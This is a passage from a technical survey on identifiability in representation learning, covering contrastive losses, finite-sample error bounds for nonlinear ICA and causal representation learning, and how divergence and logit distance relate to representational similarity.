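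Recovering single factors depends on the factors lying on a sphere. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) considers Gaussian changes around an average that may differ freely from image to image. If the size of each factor's change is the same for all images, one can rescale the factors until they change equally, rotate them, and scale them back. The new factors fit the data just as well, even if the original ones changed by very different amounts. Rusak and colleagues' model rules this out only because rescaling would turn the sphere into an ellipsoid.

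Smith's remedy is to vary the augmentation strengths from image to image and record them. For example, suppose a strength $s$ gives two position factors variances of $e^s$ and $e^{2s}$. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the new factors a covariance of $(e^s - e^{2s})/2$, which is zero only when $s = 0$. Since the ratio of the original variances changes with $s$, no single rescaling can make them equal for all images. Smith proves that factors that respond differently to the recorded strengths are then individually identifiable, and reports near-perfect recovery on synthetic data. The image experiments used simple sprites and augmentations aimed at known factors, so choosing the augmentations still required knowing which factors to vary.

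Factors that stay exactly fixed between views cause a further problem for the spherical model. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the second view cannot reach some regions of the latent space, a map that distorts distances can have a strictly lower InfoNCE loss than any orthogonal map. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem requires content that never changes, but the same property undermines recovery of the full geometry. Zaliaduonis and colleagues correct the loss for the restricted range of second views. Orthogonal maps then reach the minimum, but other maps do too, so which one is learned depends on the encoder's architecture.

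### How much more AnInfoNCE recovers

Rusak and colleagues first simulated ten latents on a sphere and rendered them with an invertible network. Five latents had a concentration of 5, and the other five had a higher or lower value that varied between runs. With InfoNCE, the $R^2$ for the more changeable latents was about zero. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well over a wide range of concentrations, and its learned weights nearly matched the true ones.

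They then generated handwritten digits from known latents with a decoder trained on MNIST. When the ten concentrations were evenly spaced from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE reached an $R^2$ of 99.7% and InfoNCE reached 77.4%. Widening the range to 200 hardly changed either score. A classifier that labelled real digits by their nearest neighbours in the representation also did better with AnInfoNCE, because InfoNCE had lost information about the changeable latents.

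The results were different for photographs. Rusak and colleagues applied the usual augmentations of SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, to CIFAR10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Since the true factors are unknown, they tested how well a linear classifier could detect five kinds of augmentation, such as changes in brightness or hue, from the representation. Guessing would score 50%.

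| Dataset and loss | Class accuracy | Mean accuracy at detecting augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR10, AnInfoNCE with outputs of any length | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

These scores come from an inner layer, which practitioners normally use because it gives better classification accuracy. The theorem concerns the final outputs, where the loss of accuracy was much greater. On ImageNet, class accuracy fell from 57.7% to 26.7%, while the detection score rose only from 53.0% to 57.1%.

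### Why better recovery lowered accuracy

InfoNCE suits classification because it tends to discard whatever the augmentations change, and practitioners choose augmentations that don't change the class. When the goal is to recover the latents, however, the brightness of a photograph matters as much as the animal in it. The classes may be harder to separate with a linear classifier when the representation also varies with brightness, even if it keeps all the information about the class.

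But the two goals do not always conflict. Rusak and colleagues trained encoders on Causal3DIdent with views made either by changing the latents or by combining augmentations.

| Views and loss | Shape accuracy | Nonlinear $R^2$ for the other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Changed latents, InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Changed latents, AnInfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Augmentations, InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Augmentations, AnInfoNCE | 0.84 | 0.65 |

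When the latents changed, AnInfoNCE recovered far more without losing accuracy. With augmentations, it recovered the other factors better but shape worse. Shape is one of the true factors in this dataset, so the last row shows uneven recovery rather than complete recovery that hurts classification.

The same was true of MNIST. When Rusak and colleagues kept the encoder and training procedure but replaced the decoder's views with augmented digits, AnInfoNCE's linear $R^2$ fell from 1 to 0.44. This was still higher than InfoNCE's 0.34, but AnInfoNCE's class accuracy was lower, at 94% against 97%. They conclude that augmentations are the main cause of the trade-off, and this controlled comparison is good evidence for that. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about recovery, because an encoder can detect that a program has brightened an image without recovering the factors of the original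 scene.

Their further tests showed that augmentations violate even the more flexible model in several ways. Augmented copies of a digit did not follow a single bell curve in the latent space, and along some directions they formed two clusters. Training and test images also had different distributions, although the theory assumes they have the same one. A classifier distinguished augmented images from unaltered ones with about 99% accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. In simulations, recovery got worse as the two distributions became easier to tell apart.

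Combining augmentations creates another problem. On Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE beat InfoNCE on both shape and the other factors whenever Rusak and colleagues used only one augmentation. With colour jitter, for example, shape accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.98 and the nonlinear $R^2$ for the other factors rose from 0.41 to 0.85. They suspect that one weight per output is too simple to describe several augmentations at once. But using a single augmentation is impractical for photographs. On CIFAR10, training with colour jitter alone reduced class accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%.

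Batch size also limits recovery. In simulations, recovery worsened as the number of latents or their concentration increased, unless the batches also grew. When second views stay very close to the first, the correct match is always the nearest image, so an encoder can solve the task without learning much of the finer geometry. Image encoders typically have 512 to 2,048 outputs, and Rusak and colleagues estimate that accurate recovery at that size would need extremely large batches even if every other assumption held.

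High class accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has recovered the factors behind its images, and low accuracy does not prove that it hasn't. Which score matters depends on how the encoder will be used. Zaliaduonis and colleagues note that a factor treated as a nuisance in training may be essential for a particular task, and von Kügelgen and colleagues urge special care in medical imaging for this reason. For example, an encoder trained with colour distortion may be excellent at telling cats from dogs but useless for judging the redness of skin.

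## From infinite data to a finite sample

An identifiability theorem assumes infinite data, so it does not bound how far a representation learned from 250,000 images may be from the true latents. Some papers state this assumption openly. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) derive their results for samples large enough to determine the distribution of the observations exactly.

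### Identifiable, consistent and accurate

Three claims about latents are easy to confuse:

- The latents are identifiable if the distribution of observations determines them, up to the stated ambiguity.
- An estimator is consistent if, for each fixed model, its error tends to zero as the sample grows.
- An estimator is accurate to within $\epsilon$ after $n$ samples if, for every model in the class, its error exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$.

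We can work out how much data to collect only from accuracy in this sense. *PAC-Causal Learnability* (Wei, Jha and Page, 2026) shows that if, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite $n$ is enough, then the target is identifiable and a consistent estimator exists, but the converse is false.

The earlier example with two batches of teapot images is a simple counterexample. Suppose we know everything about the renderer except a rotation of the two Gaussian latents, position and hue. In the second batch, let position have variance $1 + \eta$ instead of 4, while hue keeps variance 1. Any $\eta$ above zero still makes the rotated latents correlated, so the true ones are identifiable. With $n$ images from that batch, estimating the rotation from the uncorrelated axes gives a standard error of about $\sqrt{1+\eta}/(\eta\sqrt{n})$ radians.

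| Extra variance $\eta$ | Images needed for a standard error of 0.1 radians (6 degrees) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 100 million |

In every row, the latents are identifiable and the estimator converges. But no sample size is enough for all positive $\eta$, since a smaller $\eta$ always requires more images.

Wei and colleagues make the same point with instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate causal effects. An instrument shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Even a weak instrument identifies the effect, as a ratio of two covariances. But as the instrument's strength approaches zero, models with clearly different effects generate almost the same data. The number of samples needed is at least proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/S(2\epsilon)$, where $S(2\epsilon)$ is the smallest squared Hellinger distance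 (a measure of how easily two distributions can be distinguished from data) between models whose targets differ by more than $2\epsilon$. In the teapot example, this distance is proportional to $\eta^2$ times the squared angle, so halving $\eta$ requires as much extra data as halving the error we accept.

A proof may also come with an algorithm. Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, call this achievability, to distinguish it from identifiability. But an algorithm can require inputs that are hard to estimate. The one in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) uses scores, the gradients of the log density of the observations. Simulations with exact and estimated scores showed that estimating them accurately is the practical bottleneck.

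### The dataset and the batch

In contrastive training, the number of images in the dataset, $N$, and the number of candidates in each comparison, $K$, are both finite. The candidates other than the true partner are called negatives.

The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues use the entropy of the true output distribution, but an encoder turns $N$ images into $N$ points, which have no density, so we cannot compute the objective from the dataset alone. Even with a good estimate of the entropy, a sufficiently flexible encoder could memorise the training pairs, assign each pair its own random point on a grid, and send both views to that point. The pairs would align perfectly and the outputs would fill the cube evenly, but the representation would have nothing to do with content. A finite-sample guarantee therefore has to limit how flexible the encoder can be.

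The number of candidates determines how well InfoNCE approximates entropy. With squared distance as the similarity measure, the loss for image $i$ is

$$\frac{\|g(x_i) - g(\tilde x_i)\|^2}{\tau} + \log K + \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\|g(x_i) - g(\tilde x_j)\|^2/\tau}\right).$$

The first term measures alignment. The average in the last term is high when many candidates have outputs close to $g(x_i)$, so it estimates the density of outputs there, up to a constant. The expected log density is the negative entropy, so minimising the loss spreads the outputs out. As $K$ grows, the average converges to a density blurred over a distance of about $\sqrt\tau$. The temperature $\tau$ must also shrink to match the entropy exactly.

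This estimate becomes poor quickly as the number of outputs increases. Suppose the outputs are uniform on an $m$-dimensional cube and $\sqrt\tau = 0.1$. Each image then has about $K(\pi\tau)^{m/2}$ effective neighbours. In a batch of 256, each image has about 45 with one output, 8 with two and 0.04 with five. An average of one neighbour would require about 5,700 candidates with five outputs and 33 million with ten.

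The batch size $K$ also limits how much shared information the loss can measure. The loss per image is minus the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot fall below zero, and a collapsed encoder has a loss of $\log K$. The loss can therefore improve on chance by at most $\log K$, which is 5.5 nats, or 8 bits, for a batch of 256 and only 12 bits for a batch of 4,096. Content that is continuous and exactly equal in both views carries infinitely many bits of shared information, so no finite batch is large enough to measure all of it.

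Suppose an encoder records one uniformly distributed content factor, rounded to equally spaced levels. Suppose also that the temperature is close to zero, so that only candidates with the same output compete with the true partner.

| Levels recorded | InfoNCE loss per image, $K = 256$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.55 |
| 16 | 2.80 |
| 256 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

Once the encoder records 10,000 levels of this factor, encoding all the remaining content can lower the loss by at most 0.02. But in the idealised objective, leaving out a content factor makes the loss infinite, because the outputs then lie on a curve or surface inside the cube. This supports von Kügelgen and colleagues' suggestion that their encoders lost content because training compared each image with too few others. The effect depends on the temperature, however, and at $\sqrt\tau = 0.1$ adding a second factor would still lower the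 loss by roughly 1.6.

The ceiling does not rise with dataset size, and using a larger batch adds no new images, so bounds on one of these quantities give no information about the other.

### The first bound for contrastive nonlinear ICA

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave what they believe is the first finite-sample analysis of this kind. They assume $D$ latents that are independent given an auxiliary variable $u$, such as a time frame or a second view. A classifier learns to distinguish true pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs in which a random value replaces $u$. The classifier is a sum of terms $\phi_i(h_i(x), u)$, where the functions $h_i$ form the encoder. It is trained with a two-class logistic loss, which does not involve $K$.

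With infinite data, the best classifier equals $\log p(x|u) - \log p(x)$ everywhere. In the identifiability proof, taking second derivatives of this equation shows that each $h_i$ depends on just one latent. With $N$ samples, the equation holds only approximately. Lyu and Fu first show that the classifier's mean squared error falls as $N^{-1/2}$, down to a floor set by how well the network can represent the best classifier. They then replace the derivatives with differences between nearby points.

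This second step slows the rate. If the classifier has a typical error $e$, a second difference with step size $t$ has an error of about $e/t^2$, plus a term proportional to $t^2$ because the step is not infinitely small. The best choice of $t$ gives a total error proportional to $\sqrt e$. Since $e$ falls as $N^{-1/4}$, the error in the derivatives falls only as $N^{-1/8}$. The full bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\gamma_{jk}\|^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{D\,C_t(1+e^{\alpha})}{e^{\alpha/2}\sigma_*^2}\left(\mathfrak{R}_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

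Here $\gamma_{jk}$ contains the mixed second derivatives of the true latents with respect to learned latents $j$ and $k$. The complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the class of networks can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$. More data does not reduce the approximation error $\nu$. A larger network does, but it also raises $\mathfrak{R}_N$. The term $\sigma_*$ measures how differently the values of $u$ affect the latents, much as $\eta$ did in the teapot example. The constant $C_t$ bounds a fourth derivative.

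If $\nu$ is negligible, halving the typical error takes $2^8 = 256$ times as much data, or 2.56 million samples instead of 10,000. The constant is a more serious problem because it depends on $\alpha$, an upper limit on the classifier's output that depends on the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Take two latents, four weight matrices, and observations and auxiliary variables with length at most 1. If every matrix has norm at most 1, $\alpha$ is about 3.4 and the factor $(1+e^\alpha)/e^{\alpha/2}$ is 5.7. If the limit on the norms is 2, $\alpha$ is about 394 and the factor exceeds $10^{85}$. Offsetting that increase would take about $10^{340}$ times as many samples. Norms of 2 are small, since a 64-by-64 layer has a norm of about 11 under a standard random initialisation. The theorem explains why more data help, but it can't be used to work out how much to collect.

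The chosen error measure can also be zero when each true latent depends on both learned ones. This happens, for example, when the true latents are the sum and difference of the learned ones, because every mixed second derivative is then zero. The proof seems to rule this case out, because it bounds a longer vector that also contains products of first derivatives, which are nonzero here.

Lyu and Fu assume that training finds the best possible classifier for the sample, that the encoder is invertible, and that the classifier has four derivatives. Their experiments used ordinary ReLU networks, which have kinks and need not be invertible, so the theorem does not cover them. Still, the results showed the predicted trade-off. With two latents and 5,000 or 10,000 samples, widening the network first improved recovery and then made it worse. In the experiment with two views, the decline began at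 a width of 128 for the smaller sample and 256 for the larger one, but two sample sizes are too few to test the rate.

### A faster rate, and problems with its proof

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studies a similar setting and states a much better result. The required sample size is

$$n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\Delta}\right),$$

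where $d$ is the number of latents and $\epsilon$ is 1 minus the average correlation between learned and true latents. The strength of the auxiliary information, $\Delta$, is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent distributions for any two values of the auxiliary variable. Halving the error would take only four times as much data, and doubling $\Delta$ would halve the requirement. The hidden constants depend on the depth, width and weights of the network and on the smoothness of the loss.

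These relationships are plausible. In the teapot example, the divergence between the two batches is about $\eta^2/4$ for small $\eta$, so the number of images needed for a given angle is inversely proportional to $\Delta$. But the proof does not establish the general result.

The first step of the proof bounds the excess loss $E$ (the amount by which the trained encoder's loss exceeds the minimum) using an inequality of the form $E \le a\sqrt{E} + b$, where $b$ includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The resulting bound on $E$ therefore shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, but Jiang gives it as $d/n$. With the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, the rest of the proof yields a sample size proportional to $d/(\epsilon^4\Delta^2)$. Halving the error $\epsilon$ then takes 16 times as much data, which is the rate Jiang set out to improve.

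The matching lower bound has a similar flaw. The proof uses two lower bounds on $n$, one of order $d/\Delta$ and one of order $1/(\epsilon^2\Delta)$, and combines them into $d/(\epsilon^2\Delta)$. Together, two lower bounds imply only the larger of the two, not a product.

A large $\Delta$ also does not guarantee a small error. Suppose there are three Gaussian latents with variance 1, and the only difference between two batches is that the mean of the first latent shifts by 3. Then $\Delta$ is 4.5, which is large, but rotating the other two latents changes neither batch. After a 45-degree rotation, the error $\epsilon$ is about 0.2, and no amount of data will reduce it. Jiang assumes that $\Delta$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss around its minimum, but in this example the loss is flat in the direction of the rotation.

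The experiments don't fill these gaps. Jiang predicted that $\epsilon$ would fall as $n^{-0.5}$ and tried 15 training configurations. The best exponent was −0.0014, so the error barely changed with sample size. In another experiment, 5,000 samples were reportedly enough for an error of 0.10 with ten latents and $\Delta = 1$. Yet training runs with the same sample size, number of latents and $\Delta$ had errors between 0.53 and 0.65.

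Jiang attributes the flat results to imperfect optimisation. When training started near the true solution, the error did fall, from 0.576 with 500 samples to 0.513 with 10,000, but the predicted rate would have brought it down to 0.13. An extension to stochastic gradient descent assumes that the gradient is large wherever the loss is above its minimum, which rules out training getting stuck before it reaches that minimum. The formula is therefore best treated as a conjecture, and the paper's rule of thumb of $500d/\Delta$ samples is not a safe basis for planning.

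### Causal latents from a few environments

More complete results exist when the mixing is linear. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) assume that the observations are $X = BZ$, with no measurement noise, where $B$ is a $p \times d$ matrix and the latents $Z$ influence one another through linear equations. The data come from several environments, each with an unknown set of latents fixed at zero.

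If each environment affected only one latent, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to $d$. Far fewer are needed if each environment can switch off several latents at once. For any two latents, some environment must switch off the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Five environments can satisfy this condition for up to ten latents, and 13 can satisfy it for up to 1,716. The method also needs data with no latents switched off.

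Recovery works by intersecting subspaces. Suppose there are three latents and each of three environments switches off a different one. When the second latent is off, the observations lie in the plane spanned by columns 1 and 3 of $B$. When the third is off, they lie in the plane spanned by columns 1 and 2. These planes meet in a line, which gives column 1 up to scale. With finite data, the estimated planes are slightly tilted, so Lee and colleagues count directions that the planes almost share.

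Their simplified bound on the error per column is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\|\hat B - BD\|_F \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

where $D$ rescales the columns and $r$ is the largest number of latents left on in any environment that switches some off. With ten latents, five such environments, 1,000 observed variables and 100,000 samples, $r$ can be 6 and the right-hand side is 0.033, times an unspecified constant.

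The full theorem multiplies this bound by two condition numbers. One is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the observations' covariance matrices, and the other is the corresponding ratio for $B^\top B$. If both are 10, the bound rises to 3.3. If the estimated columns have length 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 3.3 is useless. Bringing the bound back to about 0.03 would take over a billion samples. Recovering the causal graph is harder still, because its bound contains the cube of the first ratio.

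The proof covers Lee and colleagues' procedure, which consists of eigenvalue calculations and thresholds. No network needs training, so there is no gap between the best solution and the one an optimiser finds. But the result does not apply to neural encoders, and measurement noise would destroy the exact subspaces it relies on.

*Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) also assumes linear mixing but allows the latents to influence one another in almost any smooth way. It requires one environment per latent, in which an intervention changes how that latent depends on its causes but need not remove the dependence. About $(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta})^4$ samples are enough to recover each latent up to a blend with its direct causes, with further constants that depend on the model and its dimensions. The method estimates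 scores with kernels instead of a neural network.

Explicit constants are rare in this literature. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives them for choosing the right causal structure, where $n \ge (2048\kappa^4/\eta^2)\log(12/\delta)$ samples are enough. Here $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are constants of the problem, and this $\eta$ is unrelated to the teapot's extra variance. If $\kappa = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1.1 million samples, and doubling $\kappa$ raises it to about 18 million. A separate bound on prediction error includes a term that does not shrink with $n$.

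### What linear rates say about neural encoders

These rates may be a poor guide for an encoder that has to undo an arbitrary renderer, because learning an unrestricted function is much harder than estimating a matrix. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, the best achievable error for an unknown function of $d$ variables with $s$ derivatives falls as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. With ten variables and two derivatives, it falls only as $n^{-1/7}$. The error measures in the table below differ, so only the growth in required data is comparable.

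| Result | What the model leaves open | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A matrix and linear causal links | About 4 times as much |
| Acartürk and colleagues | A matrix and general causal links | 16 times |
| Lyu and Fu | Any mixing that the chosen networks can undo | 256 times, until approximation error dominates |
| Standard regression, ten variables | Any function with two derivatives | 128 times |

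Jiang justifies linear growth with $d$ by pointing out that a neural network has a fixed number of parameters. But a fast rate for a fixed network describes convergence to the best encoder that network can represent, which may not recover the true latents. A larger network reduces the gap between its best encoder and one that recovers the latents, but it needs more samples.

Lee and colleagues defend the linear case as "a necessary and important first step" and point out that even consistency is poorly understood there. The linear case also matters because its lower bounds carry over to any class of nonlinear models that includes the linear ones. No method can guarantee the same accuracy for the whole class with fewer samples than the linear models alone require. In the teapot example with $\eta = 0.01$, allowing an arbitrary renderer cannot reduce the million images needed to find the rotation.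 The upper bounds of Lee and colleagues do not carry over, so they give no guarantee for an image encoder.

Nonlinear mixing also makes the assumptions harder to check. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) identifies latents without auxiliary information, provided that they affect the observed variables in sufficiently different ways. This condition must hold at every point in the latent space. The learned model must also reconstruct every possible observation exactly, but a dataset can test this only on the observations it contains.

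None of these bounds covers an image encoder trained with InfoNCE to isolate content. For such an encoder, one can instead measure how the error changes with sample size. Jiang suggests training on subsets of increasing size, measuring the error on held-out data and extrapolating the curve. This requires the true latents, which are available for rendered scenes but not for natural photographs.

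## Training that stops near the optimum

Even with unlimited data, training usually stops at a loss slightly above the minimum, but the identifiability theorems apply only to networks that reach the minimum exactly. This gap matters because, for the losses in common use, a small excess loss does not guarantee a small error in the representation.

### Models that agree up to a linear map

The problem is easiest to see in a family of models with a short identifiability proof. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that choose a label $y$ for an input $x$ from a set $S$ of candidates, with probability

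$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

The embedding $f(x)$ is the representation of the input, and the unembedding $g(y)$ is a vector for the label, both with $M$ coordinates. The family includes image classifiers, language models such as GPT-2 that predict the next token (a word or part of one), and some contrastive methods, where the candidates are pieces of other images. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x, S)$ over the correct labels.

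Suppose two models give exactly the same probabilities. They then give the same ratio of probabilities for any two labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, and the denominator cancels out of this ratio. Taking logarithms gives

$$(g(y_A) - g(y_B))^\top f(x) = (g'(y_A) - g'(y_B))^\top f'(x).$$

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. If $M$ pairs have linearly independent differences in both models, these differences form the columns of two invertible matrices $L$ and $L'$, and $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. The two embeddings are therefore equal up to an invertible linear map. Roeder and colleagues call this independence requirement the diversity condition. It requires at least $M + 1$ labels. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates has too few.

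Under the theorem, two models agree with each other, but neither has necessarily found the true factors. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between training runs "statistical identifiability" and agreement with the true factors "structural identifiability". They also point out that the result of Roeder and colleagues assumes "perfect optimization" on infinite data.

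The logarithm makes the proof fragile. If one model assigns an unlikely label a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion, the log probabilities differ by 6.9, and the embeddings can differ greatly as a result. But the effect on the loss is negligible if the label almost never occurs.

### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two models' predictions are. It is the average of $\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$ over inputs, and it equals the excess cross-entropy of $p'$ if the data come from $p$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates the two models' embeddings.

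A version of their construction with four object shapes and two coordinates shows how this happens. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its shape. All unembeddings have length $\rho$.

| Shape | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cow | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dragon | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Horse | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

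Model B is model A with the positions of the dragon and the horse exchanged. A linear map from A to B would have to leave the hare and the cow where they are. In two dimensions, only the identity map does that, and it puts the dragon and the horse in the wrong places. If the shapes are equally common, the best linear map explains half of the variance.

Now take an image of a hare, with $\rho = 10$. Model A gives the horse a probability of 0.000045 and the dragon 0.000000002, while model B gives them the opposite. Both give the hare more than 99.99%. The divergence between the models is

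$$\frac{\rho(1 - e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho} + 2 + e^{-\rho}},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $\rho$ grows.

| Length $\rho$ | Cross-entropy of either model | KL divergence | Variance explained by a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.0000006 | 0.000005 | 50% |

Nielsen and colleagues did the same with labels spaced evenly around a circle. They measured similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they have no linear relation. As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

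When every image has just one correct label, as in this example, the cross-entropy approaches zero only as the vectors grow without limit. No network with finite vectors reaches the minimum, so the exact theorem does not cover any trained classifier of this kind.

### Distances that do control the representation

A distance that is sensitive to unlikely labels can give the missing guarantee. The 2025 paper proposes one based on log probabilities. For each label, it rescales each model's log probability by how much the label's log ratio to a reference label varies across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies across inputs. Other terms do the same with inputs and labels exchanged, or compare the scales themselves. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, then a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1,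 is at most $2M\epsilon$.

This bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two coordinates but 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model. The bound also grows faster than the dissimilarity Nielsen and colleagues measured.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. The logits are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model turns them into probabilities, centred so that they sum to zero over the labels. The squared logit distance $d^2$ is the average squared difference between two models' logit vectors, and

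$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu_M},$$

where $\mu_M$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. What matters is therefore the difference in logits relative to how much the logits vary. In the example with four shapes, $d^2 = 2\rho^2$ and $\mu_2 = \rho^2$, so the bound is zero for every $\rho$. The true value is 0.5. Unlike the KL divergence, the logit distance does not make the two models look increasingly similar.

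A small divergence does imply a small logit distance if no label's probability ever falls below some $\tau$, because then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

But $\tau$ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of labels. With 50,000 tokens as labels, the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million, so even a divergence of 0.001 allows a squared logit distance of about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

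They tested the difference between the two distances with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, and others the squared logit distance. One dataset, SUB, contains synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both classes and attributes. The table gives the attribute accuracy of a linear classifier using the student's embedding.

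| Dataset and student's objective | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, KL | 0.999 | – | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, logits | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, KL | 0.48 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, logits | 0.49 | – | 0.76 |
| SUB, KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| SUB, logits | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the student trained with KL divergence classified birds slightly better than its teacher, which had a class accuracy of 0.91. But attribute accuracy, unlike class accuracy, showed a large difference between their embeddings. It was 0.92 for the teacher's embedding, while for the student's it was barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing.

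On the synthetic points and on SUB, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Teachers and students had the same architecture on these datasets, so a divergence of zero was attainable. At zero, the exact theorem would have guaranteed a linear match, given the diversity condition. The students trained on KL divergence evidently stopped short of that minimum.

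If a teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained to match its logits will copy the noise. Logit matching also needs a teacher. In ordinary training nobody knows the ideal logits, so we can compute the logit distance between two runs but not between a run and the optimum.

### Rare inputs

In the example with four shapes, the models differ on labels that almost never occur, but models can also differ on inputs that almost never occur. In a 2024 position paper on language models, Reizinger and colleagues describe models that the KL divergence barely distinguishes but that behave very differently on improbable sequences of text, even with infinite data. They call this $\epsilon$-non-identifiability. Their case study is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt.

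Suppose two models disagree only on a type of prompt that accounts for one prompt in a million. If their divergence on those prompts is 10, which is a drastic disagreement, their overall divergence is only 0.00001. A small overall divergence is therefore compatible with large disagreements on rare prompts, whereas a divergence of exactly zero would rule out any disagreement if every sequence has positive probability.

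The same applies to image encoders. In Causal3DIdent, some combinations of shape, hue and position are rare because the factors depend on each other. An encoder could encode these scenes badly with little effect on its average loss, and it would then perform worse than that loss suggests on a collection where they are common.

### Excess loss when separating content from style

Content encoders minimise a different objective, alignment minus entropy, and a small excess loss on this objective limits how much style can affect the output. In the earlier example with one content factor and one style factor, the alignment loss of an evenly spread output is $1/6$ times the share of its variance that content does not explain. The objective's minimum is zero, so the alignment loss cannot exceed the excess loss $\ell$, and style can account for at most about $6\ell$ of the variance, or 6% when $\ell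 = 0.01$.

This protection disappears if style changes only a little between views. With shifts of at most 0.1, as before, recording style adds only about 0.003 to the loss, so an encoder with a loss of 0.01 could have learned either content or style.

A small excess loss also does not show that the encoder has kept all the content. The zigzag encoder with rounded corners, described earlier, maps three different contents to the same output, and its loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. Even perfect alignment would not reveal that this encoder merges different contents.

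### Why a flat loss curve is weak evidence

Practitioners usually stop training when the loss no longer falls noticeably, but the loss can flatten before the network reaches the global minimum.

The loss may have saturated. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct label, and the predicted probability for every other label. In model A with $\rho = 10$, the gradient on the dragon's logit for an image of a hare is 0.000000002, which is almost too small to change how the dragon relates to the hare. Training can still lower the loss by making the vectors longer. Going from $\rho = 10$ to $\rho = 15$ makes the loss about 150 times smaller without changing the arrangement of the shapes.

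The InfoNCE loss also saturates once one or two factors are enough to pick out the correct match in a batch. The loss curve can then be flat even though the representation is missing most of the content.

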